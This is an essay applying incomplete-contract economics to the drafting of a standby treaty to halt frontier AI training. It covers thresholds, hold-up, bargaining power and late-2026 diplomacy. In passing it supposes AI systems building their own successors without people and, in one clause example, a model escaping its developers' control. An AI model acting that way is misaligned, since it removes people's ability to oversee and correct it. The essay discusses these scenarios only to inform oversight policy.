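# Incomplete contracts and the right to fill gaps in a standby treaty to halt frontier AI training

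## What a standby halt treaty is and why its text would have gaps

Under a standby halt treaty, states agree in advance to stop training the most advanced AI models once the treaty is activated. Activation makes the obligation to halt binding, and could come from a vote of the parties or an inspectorate's finding that a model has passed a test of dangerous ability. Until then, signatories may train whatever models they like. No such treaty was in force in early December 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, has published a draft agreement, but no state has signed it. Claims about how a halt treaty would work are therefore inferences from economic theory, drafts and the record of other treaties.

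Training is the stage at which developers make a model. Computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Frontier training produces models at or beyond the level of the best that exist, and it requires data centres full of specialised chips. The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic steps in it, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A training threshold is the amount of computation above which a treaty would restrict a run, and a halt would stop runs above it. A halt would not by itself switch off models already in use or stop anyone building products on them. The treaty's wording would determine whether the halt also covered smaller experiments or the further training that developers give to a finished model.

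### Why prepare a halt before deciding on one

In June 2026 Anthropic, which trains such models, published *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It argues that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Most of it describes how much of AI development AI now does. The length of software task that models can reliably finish alone has doubled about every four months, and by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark fear that this trend leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, and that this could happen before most institutions are ready.

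Anthropic describes an option to stop, which is less than the demand suggested by the headline of The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause must also specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Those are treaty terms, but Anthropic offers no wording for them and proposes no training threshold.

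The main reason to prepare early is that there may be too little time later. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but note that such regimes took decades to build. If the length of tasks that models can handle kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year negotiation. The argument is stronger for preparing the verification system than for drafting the text. Frightened leaders might agree on a few pages in two weeks, but nobody can recruit inspectors and register the world's AI chips in that time.

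Antitrust law is also a reason to have governments sign rather than companies. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead, examines whether American laboratories could agree among themselves to pause. It discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets set safety thresholds. A formal version of this would look to an antitrust court much like competitors agreeing to restrict output, which American law ordinarily condemns without hearing the justification. The features that would make the pause hold (commitment, notification, verification, and consequences for defectors) would also prove that an agreement existed. Felstead's cleanest remedy is a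 statute that requires developers to stop, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A treaty that states carried out through domestic legislation should have the same effect.

The Straits Times reported that White House officials and others in the industry say Anthropic overstates the risks to slow its rivals, and that many in Washington believe any slowdown would give China the lead. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's call came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic's motives matter little to the drafting problem, because anyone who wanted a halt would have to settle the same questions about trigger, release and adjudication.

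### Diplomacy in late 2026

Existing diplomacy covers talks and warnings, and no party has promised to stop training any AI system. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced both for the Chinese side, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

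The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed on the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference may be only branding, since President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. But in the definitions clause of a halt treaty, the same mismatch could determine which models' training had to stop.

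Negotiators held a first AI dialogue during the September trade talks, China's Commerce Ministry told reporters, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Both governments expected another round by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there were technical-level conversations but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen that would share testing methods and create the alert channel. A week later the governments had still announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*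 (2026).

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions no session of the AI dialogue. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most concrete result was reported by Bessent, who said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention this agreement. Even if both sides affirmed it, it would cover only the use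 of AI in war and would not restrict training.

Britain wants something broader, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails, none of which is a duty to halt: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check on them, and the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

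The incident channel, though modest, already shows how governments can agree on something and leave its details for later. EconoTimes found that public statements leave open who would staff it, which incidents qualify and what either side should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

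### Five stages

The life of a standby halt treaty would run roughly as follows.

1. **Signature.** States adopt the text. They fix some terms and leave others open, an open term being a matter that the treaty leaves for the parties to settle after signature.
2. **Advance investment.** They spend money before any crisis on inspectors, chip registers and monitoring equipment, most of which loses its value if the halt fails.
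3. **Crisis.** An accident, a test result or an intelligence report persuades enough governments that they may need the halt.
4. **Settlement of open terms.** Governments now decide, in a hurry, what they had put off.
5. **Halt.** Training above the threshold stops, and inspectors check that it has stopped, until whatever condition the parties chose lifts the restriction.

The drafters have to choose when, between the crisis and the halt, the treaty activates. If it activates before the open terms are final, training can stop while the governments argue over them, provided the text supplies a default outcome that applies if they do not agree. If activation has to wait until the terms are settled, training continues in the meantime.

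The parties' positions also change. At signature, none of them has spent much, and a state that dislikes the terms can leave with little loss. By the fourth stage, they have spent the money and delay is dangerous, more so for some states than for others.

### One term written three ways

The training threshold is one example. Suppose states sign in 2027, when a model they would all consider dangerous takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. (These figures are illustrative.) Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. Let *E* be the factor by which methods have improved since signature. If the crisis comes in 2030, when *E* = 8, the dangerous model needs only 10²⁶ ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

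| Version | Possible wording | Threshold in 2030 | What the parties can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No party shall permit a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Whether to amend the number |
| Contingent | No party shall permit a training run above 10²⁶ ÷ *E* FLOP, where *E* is the efficiency gain that a named laboratory finds with the test in the annex | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The measurement of *E* |
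| Open | No party shall permit a training run above a level that the parties shall set during the crisis | None until they agree | The number, and how to arrive at it |

The fixed threshold is easy to apply, but by 2030 it would be eight times too high. It would allow every run between 1.25 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which is enough compute to train the kind of model the states signed the treaty to prevent.

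A contingent term fixes this, but only for the change that the drafters foresaw. Such a term is a rule or formula that the parties write in advance and whose result depends on later facts. If danger came to depend less on training and more on how many copies of a model work together afterwards, the formula would still give an exact number, but that number would no longer be a good measure of the danger. Somebody also has to measure *E*, and the laboratories with the best unpublished methods have the best information about it and some reason to keep that information to themselves.

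The open version can adapt to anything that happens. But nobody has a definite duty to stop until the parties agree on a figure, and they have to agree when a few weeks matter most.

### Incomplete contracts, hold-up and the right to decide

Economists call an agreement an incomplete contract if its text does not provide for every situation that matters. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons to help with the design of goals for AI systems, but most also apply to treaties. Drafters cannot think of everything, a limit that the economist Oliver Williamson emphasised in the 1970s. Thinking and drafting also take effort. Some facts are impossible to describe precisely or to prove to an outsider, and whether a model is dangerous is currently close to being one of them. Sometimes the parties leave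 a question open because they expect to know more later. A party may also notice a gap and keep quiet because raising it would reveal what it knows. For example, a government whose laboratories were close to finding a way to train powerful models below the treaty's threshold would be unlikely to propose a clause on it.

Gaps in a contract become harmful when one party has already committed itself. In the standard example, a supplier builds a plant to make a part for one car company. Say the plant costs $10 million, and the supplier expects to earn $12 million from it after running costs. Nobody else has much use for the plant, so it would sell for only $2 million. The contract sets a price for the original part but doesn't cover a redesign. Once the plant is built, the car company redesigns the part and offers a new price, at which the supplier would earn $4 million in all. The supplier accepts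 because it would get less by selling the plant, and it ends up $6 million worse off than if it had never built.

This is hold-up, which means using another party's earlier investment or present urgency to demand better terms before cooperating. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the classic account in 1978. In their terms, the amount at risk is the difference between what the plant earns with this customer and what it would earn in its next best use, here $12 million less $2 million. Williamson stressed that many suppliers may compete for the contract beforehand, but afterwards the two firms depend on each other. The supplier can therefore also hold up the car company, by demanding a higher price when the assembly line stands idle for want of the part. The larger loss may go unseen, because a supplier who expects hold-up builds a cheaper, less suitable plant, or none.

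In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked who gets to decide about the redesign when the contract doesn't cover it. They called this power the residual control right. For treaties, a better term is residual decision right, meaning the right to decide whatever the text does not settle. In their theory, the right belongs to whoever owns the asset. If the car company owned the plant, it could order the change without asking. But then the people running the plant would have less reason to improve it, since the owner could take the gains. Moving the right to one side protects that side's investment but makes the other side's less secure.

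In a halt treaty, the inspectors and chip registers correspond to the plant, the unsettled threshold to the redesign, and a pivotal state to the customer. A state is pivotal if the halt would fail or lose most of its value without its cooperation. Such a state could wait until the others had spent their money and become frightened, then ask for a higher threshold for its own laboratories or an end to controls on the chips it may buy. Klein, Crawford and Alchian chiefly had mergers in mind as the remedy for firms that fear such demands. The United States and China cannot merge, so they would have to specify in the treaty who decides the questions it leaves open.

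## When leaving a term open is the better choice

Leaving a term open can expose states to hold-up when they bargain over it later. But a term settled at signature may be wrong by the time the treaty activates, and states would then stop the wrong training runs or lift the halt too soon. An open term is better when that error would do more harm than the later bargaining. The remedy depends on why the drafters cannot fill the gap now.

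### Where gaps come from

Some gaps concern events that nobody imagined when the treaty was signed. A treaty drafted in 2020 would probably have had no provision for models that improve by reasoning for longer before they answer, a technique that became standard several years later. Making the treaty longer would not have filled that gap. Drafters can still name a body to decide such cases when they arise, and they can avoid wording so tied to one technique that it exempts the next.

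Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that some facts are hard to prove even though the parties themselves can observe them. An intelligence service might be sure that a rival had trained a dangerous model but be unable to reveal how it knew. Drafters then have to choose a rough, measurable proxy for the danger, such as FLOP, or leave the term open.

Lawyers' fees would be trivial next to the stakes of a halt, so the main burden of drafting is the effort of thinking. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2008) models that effort, which parties limit by using rules of thumb. In the model, people know they may have overlooked a better design and can put effort into looking for one. They can also look too hard, because each side wants to avoid a weak position if the contract is later renegotiated. That seems a minor worry for a halt, since everyone gains if a government searches hard for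 loopholes and then closes them. The search becomes a problem if the government keeps a loophole instead of closing it.

A party may keep quiet about a gap in a contract to avoid revealing what it knows. Spier (1992) models this in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling* and proves that if clauses also cost something to draft or enforce, private information leaves the contract with more gaps than if both sides knew everything. In a halt negotiation, a government that asked for the right to leave at 30 days' notice would make the others suspect that it expected to leave. It might therefore say nothing about exit, even if it had an innocent reason to want the clause. A neutral secretariat could reduce this problem by presenting a standard list of clauses to every state, so that no state has to ask for one.

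Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, in *More Is Less* (2024), doubt that drafting costs and private information are enough to explain why contracts have gaps. Private information usually distorts a clause rather than removing it. Insurers, for example, may offer low-risk customers less cover so that high-risk customers won't pretend to be low-risk, but they still offer some. Spier therefore also needed a cost of writing or enforcing clauses to explain why some are missing. And some missing clauses are about events that anyone could foresee and describe. Few contracts in 2020 covered pandemics, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart knew of no evidence that firms had rushed to add such clauses afterwards. Their own explanation is that a clause for one event can make it harder to bargain over another.

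### What detail costs and when it pays

Writing costs alone can produce two different kinds of gap. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) call a contract rigid if its obligations do not vary enough with circumstances, and say it leaves discretion if it does not specify behaviour in enough detail. A fixed training threshold is rigid. A treaty that required states to supervise their laboratories, without specifying how, would leave them discretion. An open term differs from discretion because the parties have to settle it together, whereas a state with discretion decides for itself.

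Battigalli and Maggi treat a contract as a set of elementary sentences, each of which describes an event or an action and costs something to write. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) illustrates the approach with an airport guard. The guard's employer wants a passenger's passport checked if and only if the passenger has a moustache, and bags searched if and only if they are red. The guard would always rather do the opposite. In this example, a court can verify everything that happens, and nobody disputes what the words mean.

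Suppose that doing one of these tasks correctly is worth 100 to the two sides together, and that the event which calls for the action occurs 80% of the time. Describing the action costs 10 and describing the event costs 15. (These numbers are illustrative.)

- A contingent clause gets the right result every time, for a net value of 100 − 10 − 15 = 75.
- A rigid clause, which orders the action whatever happens, is right 80% of the time, for a net value of 80 − 10 = 70.
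- With no clause the guard does the wrong thing, and the value is 0.

More generally, let *S* be the value of getting the task right, *p* the probability of the event and *c* the cost of describing it. Adding the condition to a rigid clause is worthwhile when the gain, (1 − *p*)*S*, is greater than *c*. In this example the gain is 20 and the cost is 15. If the event occurred 90% of the time, the gain would fall to 10 and the rigid clause would be better. If the whole task were worth only 12, no clause about it would be worth writing.

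A condition is worth writing into the treaty when much is at stake and circumstances vary, as with the training threshold. There is little reason to write one for something like the format of inspectors' reports.

The 2008 model adds repeated dealings between the two sides, who may write a new contract in each period after seeing the circumstances. Economists call this spot contracting, and it resembles settling an open term in the crisis. The parties don't have to describe events in advance, but they have to describe the required action each time. Battigalli and Maggi find that a contingent clause is best when events are easy to describe compared with actions, and that spot contracting is best when events are comparatively hard to describe. In between, the parties may do best to begin with a simple clause and replace it with a contingent one later. Supply contracts in the American natural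 gas industry seem to have developed this way, gaining contingent clauses over the years.

In their model, more uncertainty favours contingent clauses, because parties who settle matters one at a time would have to rewrite the contract more often. Uncertainty is therefore not always a reason to wait. A longer relationship favours contingent clauses for a similar reason. This reasoning applies to a threshold that needs revision every few months. It applies less well to a term that the parties would settle once, such as who hosts the inspectorate's crisis centre, because there would be no repeated drafting to avoid.

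The model also favors open terms by letting parties see what has happened and then contract about it, with no loss except the cost of writing. Battigalli and Maggi point out that this removes the most obvious advantage of contingent clauses. They add that such clauses would be best in more cases if the parties had to write before seeing the circumstances. A halt is closer to that situation, since dangerous training may continue while diplomats write. A halt would also bring hold-up, which the model leaves out. On the other hand, the model assumes that a court can verify every event and that nobody can misread the contract. Neither would be true of a halt treaty, so formulas would go wrong more often than they do in the model.

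### How trade agreements handle the same choice

Maggi later applied this approach to treaties in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (2010), written with Henrik Horn and Robert Staiger. "Endogenously" means that the model derives the gaps, whereas other models assume them. An importing country can use a tariff to push down the price foreigners receive, so governments gain by promising one another to limit tariffs. But a government that has limited its tariff can still reduce imports by subsidizing its own producers. The negotiators therefore have to decide whether it is worth the trouble to write rules for domestic policies too.

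In the model, governments can do best by limiting tariffs and leaving domestic policy to each government's discretion, as long as domestic policy is a poor substitute for a tariff. As trade grows, governments have more to gain from evading the tariff limits, and rules on subsidies become more worthwhile. This roughly fits the history of the trading system, which had loose rules on subsidies in its early decades and stricter ones later.

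The most useful lesson from trade agreements is to cover close substitutes for whatever the treaty restricts. If a halt treaty limited only the initial training of large models, laboratories could shift their effort to further training of existing models, so the treaty should cover both from the start, even if that makes it harder to draft. Selling existing AI products is a much weaker substitute for a forbidden training run, and the treaty could leave it to national law. However, evasion is more dangerous in a halt than in trade. When a trading partner evades the rules, the others can estimate their losses and perhaps respond with tariffs. In a halt, a single successful evasion could produce the model that everyone wanted to prevent, so even fairly poor substitutes may deserve a clause.

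Trade agreements also show the risk of vague wording, which drafters often treat as an easy way to leave something open. Maggi wrote in the National Bureau of Economic Research's NBER Reporter (2011) that most disputes in the World Trade Organization (WTO) are about vague provisions or matters the agreement doesn't cover, rather than simply about enforcing clear obligations. An important job of the WTO's court may therefore be to complete the agreement. States that leave a halt treaty vague would likewise give power to whoever interprets it. If the treaty named no interpreter, each state would interpret it for itself.

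### Putting prices on three versions of a threshold

The threshold discussed earlier could be fixed, contingent or open. In this example, a wrong threshold would cause a loss of 60, in whatever units the parties use. This figure and those that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real treaty.

A fixed threshold has a 50% chance of being wrong, which would cause a loss of 60, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 60 = 30. An open term lets the parties choose the right threshold during the crisis, but a pivotal state uses the negotiation to extract concessions, and the others lose 25. A formula takes effort to draft, equivalent to a loss of 10, and is wrong 20% of the time, so its expected loss is 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22, the lowest of the three. If the formula were wrong 40% of the time, its expected loss would be 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34, and the open term would be the best choice.

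The formula and the open term are equally good when the formula is wrong 25% of the time, since 10 + 0.25 × 60 = 25. A drafter who thinks efficiency gains can be measured fairly well should therefore write the formula, while one who expects the danger to come from something other than the size of training runs should leave the term open. Reasonable people could put the probability of error above or below 25%, and I don't think anyone can yet narrow it down much further.

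These figures also depend on the parties being unable to correct an error. Suppose instead they could amend a wrong threshold in time, at a cost of 25, the same as for settling an open one.

| Version | Cost if an error stands | Cost if the parties can amend for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, wrong 50% of the time | 30 | 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 |
| Formula, wrong 20% of the time | 22 | 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 15 |
| Formula, wrong 40% of the time | 34 | 10 + 0.4 × 25 = 20 |
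| Open | 25 | 25 |

When amendment costs little, the open term ranks last because the parties must bargain in every crisis, whereas under the other versions they bargain only after an error. The case for an open term therefore depends on amendment being slow or expensive, as it often would be. A state that prefers the wrong number has a legal right to keep it and can demand something in return for giving it up, and a formal amendment may need the approval of national legislatures. In this example, the fixed threshold beats the open term as long as amendment costs less than 50. A fast procedure for changing the number might help as much as a better formula.

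### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold that has to last several years probably has more than a 50% chance of being wrong. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. Their range was five to fourteen months, or about fivefold to slightly less than twofold a year. AI systems have since taken over much of AI research, which could have raised the rate, so threefold is a working figure rather than a forecast.

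If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Years after signature | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
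| 3 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

*Computation at signature that would have matched a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the later year*

If drafters set the threshold at a tenth of the level they fear, that margin would last only about two years, because it would shrink by a factor of three each year. In the meantime, the treaty would stop a lot of harmless work.

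The simplest formula would divide the threshold by three every year. It needs no measurement, so no laboratory can distort it, but it relies on a guess about how fast methods improve. After three years, the threshold would be about 3.4 times too strict if methods had improved twofold a year, and about 4.6 times too loose if they had improved fivefold a year. Measuring the improvement would avoid that error but reopen the dispute over who measures it. A treaty could use the formula until the parties accept a measurement.

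Either formula would eventually set a threshold too low to enforce. After ten years of threefold annual reductions, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have fallen to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single modern AI chip can perform in less than a day. The threshold might still describe the danger correctly, but inspectors could not possibly find every run above it. The parties would then need a rule based on something other than FLOP.

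### The resentment that flexible terms can cause

In 2008, Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed a second objection to open terms, besides hold-up. They argued that a contract shapes what people feel entitled to. If it permits several outcomes, each side hopes for a good one, and a side that gets less feels aggrieved. It then does the minimum the contract requires, which Hart and Moore call shading. A rigid contract causes less grievance but cannot adapt. In a halt, a government that resented the final threshold might admit inspectors as promised but issue their visas slowly and interpret every data request as narrowly as it could.

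Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the idea with students in Zurich. Most sessions had 14 buyers and 14 sellers, whom the researchers reshuffled into groups of two buyers and two sellers for each of 15 rounds. A product of normal quality was worth 140 points to a buyer and usually cost a seller 20 to make, but there was a 20% chance that it would cost 80. Each buyer first chose a type of contract, and the two sellers then competed for it in an auction that began at 35 points.

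Under a rigid contract, the auction fixed the price. In the bad case, when the seller's cost was high, that price was too low to cover it, so there was no trade and each side received 10 points. Under a flexible contract, the auction set only a minimum, and the buyer chose the final price after both sides had seen the cost. The buyer could pay up to 140 and had to pay at least 95 in the bad case. The seller then chose the quality. Low quality reduced the product's value to the buyer by 40 points and cost the seller 5 points more than normal quality, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

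With such sellers, a buyer would expect 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 45 = 93 points from a flexible contract and 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 10 = 86 from a rigid one. But when costs were low, the students acting as sellers delivered normal quality in 94% of rigid contracts and only 75% of flexible ones, even though buyers paid more under the flexible contracts (51.1 points on average, against 40.7). Buyers earned 77.9 points from rigid contracts and 68.9 from flexible ones. They chose rigid contracts half the time overall, and more often towards the end.

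The result supports Hart and Moore, but it is weaker evidence against open treaty terms than it looks. Sellers earned more under flexible contracts, and the two sides' average earnings added up to about 96 points under both contract types. Flexibility therefore mostly shifted earnings from buyers to sellers, and a treaty's drafters should care about the total as well as who gets it. The bad case was also fairly rare. If behaviour in each case had stayed the same, buyers would have earned more under flexible contracts once the bad case became about 48% likely. The fixed threshold in the example above is wrong slightly more often than that, 50% of the time.

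Competition mattered as well. In another version, Fehr and colleagues drew the prices at random from the earlier auction results, so that sellers faced the same prices without having competed for them. Sellers with rigid contracts then provided normal quality 84% of the time, down from 94%, and rigid contracts were no longer significantly more profitable for buyers. In *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder also removed the auction but told buyers the price before they chose a contract, and the figure fell to 67%. People seem to accept a low fixed price when a market has produced it. No market would set the terms between the United States and China, because neither can get the other's restraint from anyone else. A fixed threshold might therefore cause resentment too, especially in a government that felt it had signed under pressure.

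When the researchers lowered the maximum price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95, buyers had only one price available in the bad case. The share of normal quality in that case rose from 70% to 95%, although sellers received slightly less. The researchers ran only two sessions of this version, but the difference was large. The result suggests that states that leave a threshold open should agree on a range in advance, perhaps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so that nobody can hope for something far outside it.

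Adding detail can cause resentment in another way, which is how Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart explain missing clauses. A treaty might set a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for a crisis in which a model escapes its developers' control, and 10²⁵ for one in which criminals use a model to build a weapon. If thieves then steal a model, which the text does not cover, the government that wants a strict halt will cite the lower number and its opponent the higher one, and each will think the treaty supports its position.

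In their model, each side feels entitled to a share ½(1 + β) of the gains from renegotiation, where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much people favour themselves. If β is 0.2 and the gains are 100, each side feels entitled to 60, so their claims exceed the gains by 20 and leave them disappointed by that amount in total. Clauses about other events can widen the gap, because each side uses the clause that suits it as the baseline for measuring the gains. If the parties agree about what a reasonable division is, leaving the extra clause out is better in the model. If they disagree, as the American and Chinese governments might, leaving it out is better only when the clauses would suggest very different terms. This is an argument for setting a threshold with one formula that covers every kind of crisis, instead of a separate number for each.

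### Sorting the terms of a halt treaty

Drafters could therefore apply a rough test to each term. If the right answer would be much the same in every plausible crisis, they should fix it at signature. If the answer would vary, they should look for something inspectors can measure that tracks it well, and write a formula based on that. They should leave the term open only if they can find no such measure, and then agree on limits and on who decides. If the halt could not begin without an answer, the treaty also needs a provisional rule, whichever option the drafters choose.

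A formula is the natural choice for the training threshold, because the right number changes every year and efficiency gains are measurable to some extent. The formula should have an upper and a lower limit, because a bad measurement could otherwise produce an absurd result. The parties also need a way to replace FLOP altogether if it stops tracking the danger. The treaty has to leave the replacement open, since nobody knows what it would be.

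The treaty should specify the basic right of entry to large data centres and the notice period, because inspectors will need to enter at short notice in any crisis. States that pay for inspectors in advance also need to know that the inspectors will be let in, and a government with something to hide would have a strong reason to bargain over access at the last minute. The choice of monitoring equipment can wait for a technical annex, because equipment will improve and a dispute about it need not keep inspectors out.

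The duration of the halt is the term with the strongest case for leaving open. The parties would want to lift the halt when they could train frontier models safely, but they have no agreed test for that. A fixed period of two years, for example, might end before anyone knew how to do so or continue long after. Fixed review dates would still help, because governments could plan around them and nobody would have to request a meeting. Drafters should be careful about what happens between reviews, since a halt that lapses without a new vote gives power to the states that want to resume training.

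**Cost sharing.** The running costs of inspection suit a formula based on national income or the number of AI chips in each country. Both are measurable, and a moderate error would only make some states pay somewhat too much. Compensation for companies whose training stops is harder to set in advance, because their losses depend on products they never built and their governments would have reason to exaggerate those losses. The treaty could cap total compensation at signature and leave individual awards for later, as long as the halt doesn't wait for agreement on them.

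## How open terms give a needed state bargaining power in a crisis

If the treaty leaves the length of the halt open, a state whose participation is essential can withhold agreement to win concessions from the others when they negotiate it. States that expect this will spend less on inspectors and chip registers beforehand. A small model shows how much less, using illustrative numbers that could be in billions of dollars.

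### Two states and one open term

State A fears an AI disaster and can prepare for a halt before any crisis. If A invests *x*, the halt will be worth *v*(*x*) = 20√*x* to A, so spending four times as much doubles the value. State B does not care whether training stops, but the treaty left open a term that can't be settled without B's consent. If the two states agree, the halt begins and A pays B the agreed amount. Otherwise there is no halt, B gets nothing and A has wasted its investment.

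Suppose first that A did not need B. An extra unit of spending adds 10/√*x* to the value of the halt, so A should keep spending until this falls to 1, at *x* = 100. The halt is then worth 200 and the net gain is 100. This is the most the two states can gain between them, so *x* = 100 is the efficient investment.

Now suppose that A needs B's consent and that they split the gains from agreement equally. By the time they bargain, A has spent *x* and cannot get it back, so they divide the whole value of the halt without deducting A's costs. A keeps 10√*x*, and an extra unit of earlier spending raises A's share by only 5/√*x*. That increase falls to 1 at *x* = 25, so A spends 25. The halt is then worth 100, and A pays B 50. The net gain is 75, of which A gets 25 and B gets 50.

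A has good reason to invest so little. If it had invested 100, the halt would have been worth 200 to it, but after paying B 100 it would have had no net gain.

The payment of 50 transfers money from A to B and leaves their combined total unchanged. That total is 25 below the efficient outcome because A never hired the inspectors.

If the drafters could settle the term at signature, A could pay B a fixed 50 for its consent then. The payment would no longer depend on how much A invested, so A would invest 100 and end up with 50. That is 25 more than under the open term, and B would be no worse off. This assumes that B keeps its word and that the drafters know what to write, which they don't for duration.

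Money is also the least harmful form of payment. Governments might find it embarrassing to pay a rival to stop training dangerous models. An exemption for B's own laboratories would probably attract less criticism at home, and B might prefer it. But suppose each unit of benefit B gets from the exemption takes 2 units off the value of the halt to A. Under the usual formula for an even bargain, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, A still keeps 50 of the 100, but B gets only 25. A invests 25 as before, so the net gain drops from 75 to 50.

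### More states with a veto

If three states each have to consent and they divide the gains equally, A keeps a third. It invests about 11, the halt is worth about 67, and the net gain is about 56. In general, if A keeps a fraction *s* of the value, it invests 100*s*² and the net gain is 200*s* − 100*s*². With ten such states, A would invest 1 and the net gain would be 19.

The veto holders would also do better with fewer vetoes. In the three-state case, the two states other than A receive about 22 each. If those two negotiated as a bloc and split half the total equally, A would invest 25 and each of them would receive 25.

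The equal division is an assumption, and the theory behind it is weaker for three states than for two. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, offers a model in which *n* bargainers each get 1/*n*, but notes that there is no standard theory of how several parties bargain move by move. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns to propose a division. If the players are fairly patient, any division can be a stable outcome. If a player asks for more than the expected share, someone refuses, because the others now expect whoever refuses to get everything in the next round. A third is therefore a convenient figure for A's share, which could be much higher or lower.

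### What urgency does to the shares

An equal split is reasonable if delay hurts both sides equally. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) worked out what happens if it hurts one side more. In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and each can accept the other's offer or make a counter-offer in the next round. Both would rather have a given share now than later.

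Suppose A and B take turns making one offer a day, and each day of delay takes 3% off what a deal is worth to A and 1% off what it is worth to B. When A proposes, it only has to offer B what B would gain by refusing and making its own proposal tomorrow. Let *a* be the share A keeps when it proposes, and *b* the share B keeps when B proposes. Then 1 − *a* = 0.99*b*, and likewise 1 − *b* = 0.97*a*. The solution is *a* ≈ 0.252 and *b* ≈ 0.756, so A gets about a quarter whoever proposes first. As the time between offers shrinks, A's share approaches B's rate of loss divided by the sum of the two rates, which here is 1/(3 + 1), or a quarter.

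With a quarter, A invests 6.25. The halt is worth 50, A pays B 37.5, and the net gain is about 44.

| Situation | A's share | A invests | Value of the halt | A pays | Net gain to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does not need B | All | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| B loses from delay three times as fast as A | 3/4 | 56.25 | 150 | 37.5 | 93.75 |
| Both lose equally fast | 1/2 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Three equal vetoes | 1/3 | 11.1 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
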